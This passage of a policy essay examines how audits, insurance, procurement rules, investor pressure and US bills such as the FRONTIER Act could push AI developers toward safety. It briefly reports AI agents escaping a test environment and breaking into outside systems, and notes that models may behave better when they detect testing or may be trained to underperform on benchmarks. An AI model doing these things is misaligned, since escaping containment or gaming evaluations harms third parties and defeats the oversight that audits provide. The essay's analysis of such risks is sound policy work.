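Ohio has tried a similar bargain for data breaches. Since November 2018, a business there has had an affirmative defence when it is sued for negligence or a similar wrong over a breach allegedly caused by poor security. To use it, the business must have written and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST. The programme can be simpler for a small business than for a large one. When a framework is revised, businesses have a year to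 conform to the new version.

Ohio's law and the 2025 version of SB 813 both offered an affirmative defence. An Ohio business needs no certificate or outside audit, but it must prove in court that it followed its programme, so a judge or jury still examines its conduct. Under SB 813, by contrast, an AI company could have ended that examination by producing a certificate from an organisation it had hired.

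Ohio could also rely on security frameworks that specialists had used and revised for years. Frontier AI has no frameworks as settled as those, and companies have hardly any to follow for loss of control.

There is very little evidence that the Ohio law has made businesses more secure. Few court decisions seem to have depended on the defence, perhaps because many breach cases settle or fail for other reasons. Businesses rarely publish details of their security, and those that improved it may have been responding to ransomware or customers' demands. The related laws that Utah and Connecticut passed in 2021 show only that legislators like the idea. Researchers could compare breaches in these states before and after each law took effect, although they would have to allow for businesses becoming better at detecting breaches.

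Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, objecting that it would reward companies for doing the minimum. Immunity creates the same problem in the invented example, where the company does what the auditor requires and then stops.

Connecticut's version is probably a better model for AI than Ohio's. It protects a business with a suitable security programme from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, but the business still has to compensate the people it harmed. An AI company protected this way would still have to pay for accidents, so it would have a reason to take precautions its auditor hadn't thought of.

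Any such protection should also cover only what the auditor examined. The invented audit of biological-weapons filters, for example, excluded the theft of model weights and expired after six months. That audit could reasonably help the company if an attacker defeated the filters in an unforeseen way during those six months. It should not help if someone stole the weights, or if the company had hidden a relevant document or ignored a finding.

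### Safe harbours for outside researchers

"Safe harbour" can also mean a rule that protects researchers who look for faults. A researcher who tries to make a commercial model misbehave may break the company's terms of service. The company could close the researcher's account, and might threaten to sue under laws against hacking or evading digital locks.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow reasonable rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and would let someone independent help decide who qualified, because a company could otherwise favour friendly researchers.

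American law only partly protects such researchers. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who studies whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, since that isn't obviously computer security research.

In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into AI systems from the law on digital locks. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service. That makes the promise about accounts at least as important as the promise not to sue, since a researcher whose account is closed can't finish the work.

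A safe harbour for researchers is much easier to justify than one for companies. It makes dangerous faults more likely to become known, and it doesn't stop an injured person from suing the developer. It needs limits, because an attacker could claim to be doing research. The rules could require researchers to avoid other people's private data, to stop once they had demonstrated a fault, and to give the company a fixed time to repair it before publishing.

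## Can insurers, buyers and investors reward safer companies?

Protection in court is only one way to reward a company for undergoing an audit. An insurer could charge it lower premiums, a large customer could refuse to buy from its unaudited rivals, and investors could pay more for its shares. Any of these would increase the reward *b* in the two-company game.

### How an audit changes a premium

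Suppose a company sells an AI agent that makes payments for other businesses, and wants insurance against claims from those customers. The insurer expects a 4% chance each year of a $25 million loss, which averages $1 million a year. It adds 40% for its costs, profit and doubts about the estimate, so the annual premium is $1.4 million. If an audit persuades the insurer that the chance is only 2%, the premium falls to $700,000. The company therefore gains if the audit and any improvements cost less than $700,000 a year.

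An insurer that can't tell how much a precaution helps can still make it a condition of cover. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a company's staff to log in with a second proof of identity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that AI insurers could require defences against hidden instructions that hijack a model. An insurer can also exclude a risk, which leaves the company to pay for any losses from it.

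Insurers have financial reasons to promote safety. The Institute for Law and AI points out that lower risk lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers, and that they keep the savings when an existing client becomes safer. But a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

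### Two cases where it worked

In 1893, insurers worried that the many new electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair could start a fire, and electrical engineer William Merrill inspected the wiring. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products, published standards and sent inspectors to factories to check that labelled goods still matched the tested sample.

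Fire insurers had to pay for a burnt house no matter whose lamp had started the fire, so they all gained from safer lamps. Fires were common enough to reveal which products were dangerous, and the laboratory could repeat its tests. Manufacturers wanted the label because insurers, shops and city inspectors asked for it. Everyday AI errors are also common and fairly easy to test for, but an AI system, unlike a lamp, may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

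American nuclear operators began inspecting each other after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit plants, grade them and recommend improvements. Trout explains that the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

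He considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though the institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal oversight also became stricter after the accident. The institute also relied on the regulator's power to close plants, and it once got an operator's two top executives removed by giving the regulator damaging information. Ordinary insurance had been less effective, since a commercial insurer already covered Three Mile Island's liability before the accident.

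AI companies also share a reputation, but they would find it harder to copy the arrangement. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies and could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, so each could lose customers by showing the other its mistakes.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Depending on the form, they remove cover for injury, property damage or harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create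 text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes.

A lawyer who represents policyholders told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that she expected insurers to adopt such exclusions rapidly, but neither she nor Verisk knew how many had done so. By November, the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thought insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. She also thought many businesses had lost protection without noticing, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

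Other insurers see an opportunity. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds, for example, that Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines, while Armilla emphasises models that invent facts. The comparison relies on public materials, often marketing, so it shows what insurers claim to cover, not what they would pay. Many other losses fall under older policies that never mention AI, and insurers and policyholders may have to argue about those in court.

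An exclusion gives a business some reason to be careful, because it will have to pay for its own accidents. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the business or offer a discount for an audit, and a business that doesn't know about the exclusion won't change its behavior.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, is trying to link insurance to audits. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and social effects of AI agents.

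According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the AIUC-1 standard, AIUC helps a company fix gaps and then tests its AI agent for problems such as data leaks and harmful outputs before an audit. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says auditors must review the agent's code, settings and logs. Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, collects audit evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained insurance for its agents through the certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

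AIUC writes the standard, helps clients meet it, tests them and certifies them. An ordinary auditor with so many roles would have a serious conflict of interest. Insurance can reduce the conflict, because an insurer that relies on a worthless certificate has to pay when the AI agent fails. How well this protects the public depends on how AIUC and the insurers it works with split the losses. The scheme is too new for claims records to show whether certified agents cause less harm.

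The certificate mostly covers problems that worry business customers, so a voice agent could pass every test even if the model behind it could help someone make a pathogen.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurance works best when clients have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the accidents are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is well below 1%. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

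Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that current AI tests "were not designed for underwriting" and don't measure whether failures would strike many clients at once, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Most insurers instead judge how a client manages AI, such as who approves its use, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, but a client can present good procedures for a dangerous system.

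The possible losses are also too large for insurers to cover. Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which is 0.4% of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

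Insurers can sometimes price a risk well even when there have been few past accidents. A 1981 study found that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident for every 400 years that a reactor ran, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one for every 20,000. Trout notes that the later record supported the insurers. But reactors change slowly and insurers can inspect them. He also finds that insurers failed badly with risks they hadn't thought of, including the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

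Cyber insurance has a mixed record. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, a submission to the US Treasury by a Washington think tank, describes a market worth more than $14 billion a year that still has gaps in coverage, volatile prices and disappointing underwriting. Trout is more positive, because cyber insurers stayed profitable through several large attacks. But he concedes that they may still be poor at telling careful clients from careless ones, which they must be able to do before they have a basis for rewarding a good audit.

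Safer companies could save a lot on premiums if insurers covered catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, at least for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and a 10% discount could pay for a moderately thorough audit. However, he expects the largest developers to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries unless the law forbids it, and a subsidiary would have little reason to be strict with its parent.

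### What customers can require

A large customer can require an audit in its contract and specify the risks to be covered, the level of assurance and the auditor's qualifications. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this when they buy AI services, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. They would also require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

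The American government already buys cloud computing in roughly this way. Under a programme called FedRAMP, cloud services have normally needed a security assessment, usually by an accredited outside firm, before federal agencies could use them. The White House budget office's rules for buying AI are less demanding. In its April 2025 memoranda, the office told agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions and to monitor what they buy. In December 2025 it added contract terms for language models on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and told agencies to request documents such as model cards. None of these memoranda requires an outside audit of the developer.

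California's 2024 guidelines require bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell, and state departments then assess the risk themselves. British guidance from the same year suggests questions about AI that departments can ask bidders, but the questions are optional.

Britain is stricter about cybersecurity. Since 2014, suppliers have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate, or something equivalent, for many central government contracts that involve personal data or IT services. The certificate covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. To get the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire that an outside certifier reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests the company's systems.

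The British government says organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is probably partly because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. The wealth manager St James's Place provides somewhat better evidence, because it required the Plus certificate from more than 2,000 partner businesses, including those that might not have volunteered. It reported about 80% fewer security incidents, though without a comparison group.

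In the government's 2024 survey, ten years after Cyber Essentials launched, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed it. A purchasing rule could reach a larger share of frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and most want government contracts. But Brundage and colleagues note that some, such as Safe Superintelligence, put little emphasis on selling anything yet.

A powerful customer may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US defence department turned against the company. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Other companies could conclude that keeping a restriction would lose them business.

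### Does a stock market listing help?

Investors could demand audits before they buy shares. Shareholders might also sue a listed company that went without audits if an accident caused its share price to fall, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

Shareholder lawsuits can change how a company is run. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of failing to oversee safety. The 2021 settlement required Boeing to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint someone employees could take safety concerns to. But the reforms came after the deaths, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

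Google and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, but that hasn't made them unusually transparent. Both placed in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index.

Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November 2026, too short a time to judge the effect of listing. The prospect of listing didn't stop the company from suggesting, days after it filed, that the world might benefit from a coordinated slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Eleven days after trading began, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks. There is no sign that shareholders asked for either step.

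American securities law encourages companies to warn investors about risks, but a warning in a prospectus protects a company from the complaint that it hid a danger even if it does nothing to reduce that danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers would word a warning about ending civilisation. Investors can hardly include that risk in a share price, because if everyone died, shares in a careful AI company would be worth as little as shares in a careless one.

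### Ratings, surveys and what people buy

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies with the help of outside experts. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, while OpenAI received a D+ and Meta an F. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep extremely advanced AI under control.

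The higher grades don't prove that the index improved companies' conduct, because its criteria changed between editions and companies faced other pressures. For instance, xAI published a safety framework in 2025, but it had promised governments one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's D+ had no obvious effect on its customers. ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users when that grade appeared to about 800 million ten months later.

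In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Someone can sincerely hold this view and still use ChatGPT, since one person quitting would hardly affect OpenAI. People have more reason to support a rule that binds every company than to make a sacrifice on their own, so the survey is better evidence of how they might vote than of what they will buy.

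Businesses show a similar gap between saying they want AI insurance and buying it. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Kenneally says most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI. Some of them may have found nothing suitable on sale, but the survey may also overstate demand, since businesses could say they would pay more without having to do so.

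In an experiment at MIT, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker tested more directly whether people act on the concerns they state. They offered some students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more likely to give real addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. The study was small and wasn't about AI, but it is relevant because the loss of privacy fell partly on other people.

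Customers sometimes punish a company. When OpenAI made a deal with the defence department during the department's dispute with Anthropic, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to the contract. People were reacting to a simple and very public choice between two companies, and a finding deep in a safety report is unlikely to have the same effect.

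### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The table shows how strongly each group would usually feel four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Insurer | Customer | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent often makes mistakes in a customer's accounts** | Pays frequent claims and can learn to price them | Notices and can switch | Loses sales |
| **A model leaks a customer's secrets** | Pays if the policy covers it | May notice only afterwards, so has reason to ask for an audit | Loses money after a scandal |
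| **A criminal uses a model to attack a stranger's business** | Pays if the developer is liable and insured | Usually notices nothing | Loses money if the stranger sues successfully |
| **A model helps cause a pandemic** | Has probably excluded it or capped the payment | Suffers with everyone else, but can do little to prevent it alone | Can lose the whole investment, but no more |

A bank choosing an AI model might consider two optional safeguards. One would save the bank $200,000 a year in mistaken payments, and the other would prevent an average of $2 million a year in harm to strangers. The bank has a reason to pay up to $200,000 for the first, but no commercial reason to pay for the second, although it does ten times as much good. A developer that includes the second safeguard anyway has to charge more or earn less than a rival that leaves it out.

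A government can insist on the second safeguard when it buys AI, because it is supposed to care about the strangers too. Some investors also have a reason to insist on it. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed to list, so the most its shareholders could lose through their Anthropic shares is less than a fifth of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe. A pension fund that owns a little of almost every large company would lose much more through its other holdings, so it would have good financial reasons to ask Anthropic for an audit, even if the audit slightly reduced Anthropic's profits.

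## Which parts should be compulsory, and for whom?

Anthropic can decline a pension fund's request for an audit, but a legislature can require one. How much a legislature needs to require depends partly on what companies do voluntarily.

### What voluntary promises achieved

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House are a fairly direct test of whether companies keep voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each of the eight commitments and looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven of the sixteen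 scoring zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well, because Wang and colleagues could only give credit for what companies had disclosed. A high score also doesn't prove that a company is safe. OpenAI scored high, and the following summer one of its agents escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours, and made adopting them a condition of membership.

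*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from plants owned by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those from other companies' plants between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members tended to pollute more than their peers before the programme started. Afterwards they cut emissions no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they did so more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without explicit penalties can attract companies that want the reputation it brings but don't intend to do what it requires.

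In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme may have helped companies prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid. If so, a voluntary AI scheme might work well against agents that delete customers' files but badly against models that help a stranger make a pathogen. None of these studies was an experiment, but their results fit the way customers and insurers treat the two kinds of harm.

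### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement applies to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Each year the company must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and assesses the internal controls that should keep it compliant. The auditor must explain each deviation in a report and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

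An audit like this could settle some of the disputes that disclosure laws leave open. For example, the auditor could find out which model Google's "Deep Think" mode was running on when Google said the mode needed no new evaluations. But it's only a compliance audit, so a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the penalty for refusing an audit is small. The first fine would be at most $1 million, about the cost of a moderately thorough audit. Later violations would carry higher fines, so a company that skipped the audit every year would eventually lose money, but too little for its shareholders to notice.

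### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would add an adequacy assessment for the biggest companies. It began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covered education, the workforce and international cooperation. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Daniel King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's limits on state law.

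Obernolte and Trahan kept the parts on frontier safety, narrowed the limits on states, and introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

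| | Every frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue over three years** | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| **AI spending over three years** | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| **Main duties** | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government every year | Hire a licensed IVO and respond to its findings |
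| **Outside check** | None | Compliance audit every year | Adequacy assessment at least every six months |

The bill's incident rules are broader than California's. They cover the theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal might therefore count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Members of the public could report incidents too.

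The smallest developers may have to disclose less in their model reports than it seems. A report must cover each catastrophic risk assessment the company conducted under its framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller one could apparently have no assessments to report.

In the middle tier, the auditor could see any records and interview any employees reasonably needed to check whether the company followed its framework. The company could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, as in Illinois.

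In the top tier, the IVO would also judge whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards were good enough. It would have to cover models the company uses only internally, which Transluce can study at OpenAI but can't write about publicly. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report to the government and the company. That would partly solve the problem of audits going out of date, provided the IVO kept monitoring the company closely enough to notice such information.

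### Companies the tiers would miss

A developer counts as very large only if both its revenue and its spending are high. King wants either one to be enough, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything.

The same flaw affects the middle tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money over three years and earned $40 million would fall below the $50 million revenue threshold, so it would be exempt from the yearly audit and the safety framework as well as the IVO. The heavier duties in the state laws also depend on revenue, so they wouldn't apply to it either.

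Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, defends the thresholds as a way to spare startups and smaller innovators. That is a good reason for a spending threshold, since a company that spends $10 billion on AI isn't small, but a weak reason to add a revenue threshold. A company without customers may need more outside scrutiny, because it has no buyers who can ask for an audit.

King's other criticism concerns the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials could raise but not lower. Suppose a model with dangerous abilities takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. In two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations under the Act. The bill requires officials to consider efficiency improvements when they set the threshold, although such improvements would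 usually be a reason to lower it.

King would let officials raise or lower the computing-power threshold. Better still, he would also cover any model that scored high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. A benchmark measures something closer to what people fear, but a developer learns the score only after training the model, and could train it to do badly on the test. Computing power is easy to estimate before training. The two triggers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both.

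*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would base the strictness of the rules on how dangerous a model is rather than on its developer's finances. The US government already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories into biosafety levels, each with its own safeguards. Under the proposal, government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write similar levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

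This is the most logical way to decide who should face the strictest rules, and it would cover the laboratory with no revenue. But officials would have to measure the danger first. They could make a reasonable attempt for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but for loss of control, Cotra objects that nobody has a settled method. Spending is a crude substitute for measuring danger, but an accountant can check it.

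### What happens after a bad assessment

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost a company $365 million. That is much more than the normal penalty for one continuing failure under any of the state laws, but less than 2% of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

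Surprisingly, the bill sets no fine for a very large developer that receives a terrible assessment from its IVO and carries on as before. The government could fine the company for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting its response to the IVO's report. Within 14 days of the report, the company must describe what it has done or intends to do, which could be very little, and the IVO then gives its opinion of that answer.

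The Department of Commerce could partly close this gap, because the bill instructs it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Publishing the report would also put some pressure on the company, and a victim's lawyer would find it very useful. But the current bill clearly makes the assessment compulsory, while it is much less clear about whether a company has to pass.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order would cost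 up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the power could cover a model that carries a serious risk today, even if nobody expects a disaster soon. A company couldn't challenge an order in court until the Secretary had made it final, except on constitutional grounds.

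An official could abuse this power to punish a company that had annoyed the government. The bill offers some protection, since the Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing and notify Congress within three days. It would also bar every other official, including the President, from restricting a model on these grounds by any other route.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic wants more protection than that. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

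Both bills would make outside assessments of catastrophic risk compulsory. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Department of Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators under such a system to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit, and the Gujarat experiment suggests he is right.

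To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would give no special weight to its opinion or the evaluators'. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of not stopping the model.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, given its dispute with the defence department earlier in the year. Mowshowitz thinks the draft shows that the company fears rules enforced against itself more than rules the government can't enforce against anyone. Courts can act quickly when they have to, so requiring a judge's approval wouldn't by itself make the power useless. The one-sided list of harms and the lack of any standard for evaluators are harder to defend.

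Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, AI systems that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

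### Schemes that companies can decline

Several governments have chosen voluntary schemes instead. Connecticut has its pilot, California has SB 813, and Virginia's study was due to report by 1 November 2026. The federal government's June 2026 order on AI security also relies on developers to volunteer their models for review. The order came in the same few weeks as the Great American AI Act and the Illinois legislature's vote, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

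Voluntary schemes are easy to try and correct, and they can help prepare for compulsory ones. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would take effect a year after the government first licensed an IVO with room for a client. If no organisation qualified, very large developers would never have to hire one. An organisation that had spent two years assessing willing companies in Connecticut would be more likely to qualify than one with no experience.

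The riskiest companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme, as they can under SB 813. Responsible Care could at least make its codes a condition of belonging to the trade association, but a developer that declined an audit in Connecticut would lose only the certificate.

### Who wants what

Fathom, which hoped to certify companies under the original SB 813, would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risk and leave it voluntary for other harm. It has an interest in creating work for certifiers, but the division is sensible, because customers can demand checks themselves, while other people at risk can't. The evidence from Responsible Care also lends the division some support.

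Some harms are hard to classify. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot is a customer, but may not notice the problem or switch to another product. A legislature could reasonably make checks compulsory for such harms too, even though they fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe.

OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is easy to explain with the two-company game. OpenAI already admits four outside assessors, and a compulsory system would impose similar burdens on its largest rivals. That isn't a reason to oppose the bill, because the purpose of a compulsory rule is to change the payoffs for every company at once.

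The Business Software Alliance would rather wait for international standards, but Congress could require companies to give access and publish findings now, and delay only the pass mark until experts agree on one. That would also suit Cotra, who wants more published evidence first.

People who campaign for stricter rules disagree about the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the June draft harmful on balance, but its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, described it as the strongest safety proposal to date, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Purser particularly praised the auditing provisions, which fits AVERI's focus, but still wanted changes.

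Others think Congress should demand more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July version still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could report a critical safety incident through the public channel, but the bill wouldn't protect them from being fired, and the channel doesn't cover reports that a company misled its auditor. This is a serious omission because auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look, and California and Illinois have already shown how to fix it.

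### Prospects after the elections

The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress in the autumn. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills between the start of the summer and 17 September, but none had reached the floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

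Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan seems to be preparing for that. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text soon, according to Targeted News Service. As a Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, she will be in the majority on one of the two committees that received the original bill.

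On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican outlined a competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, backed by fines and emergency powers. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The two proposals share many requirements for companies, so the disagreement may be mostly about what states can add.

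Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard but that state laws will continue to vary. President Trump would have to sign a bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. His administration strongly opposed state laws like the one in Illinois, so he may be more willing to accept a federal law that replaces them than one that allows more of them.

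Even if the July version passed quickly, its requirements would take time to apply to companies. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the first compliance audits would be due within a year. The Department of Commerce would have until late December 2027 to write the rules for licensing IVOs. If licensing the first IVO took another six months, OpenAI and the other very large developers wouldn't have to hire one until the middle of 2029.

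## Can open and closed developers compete under the same rules?

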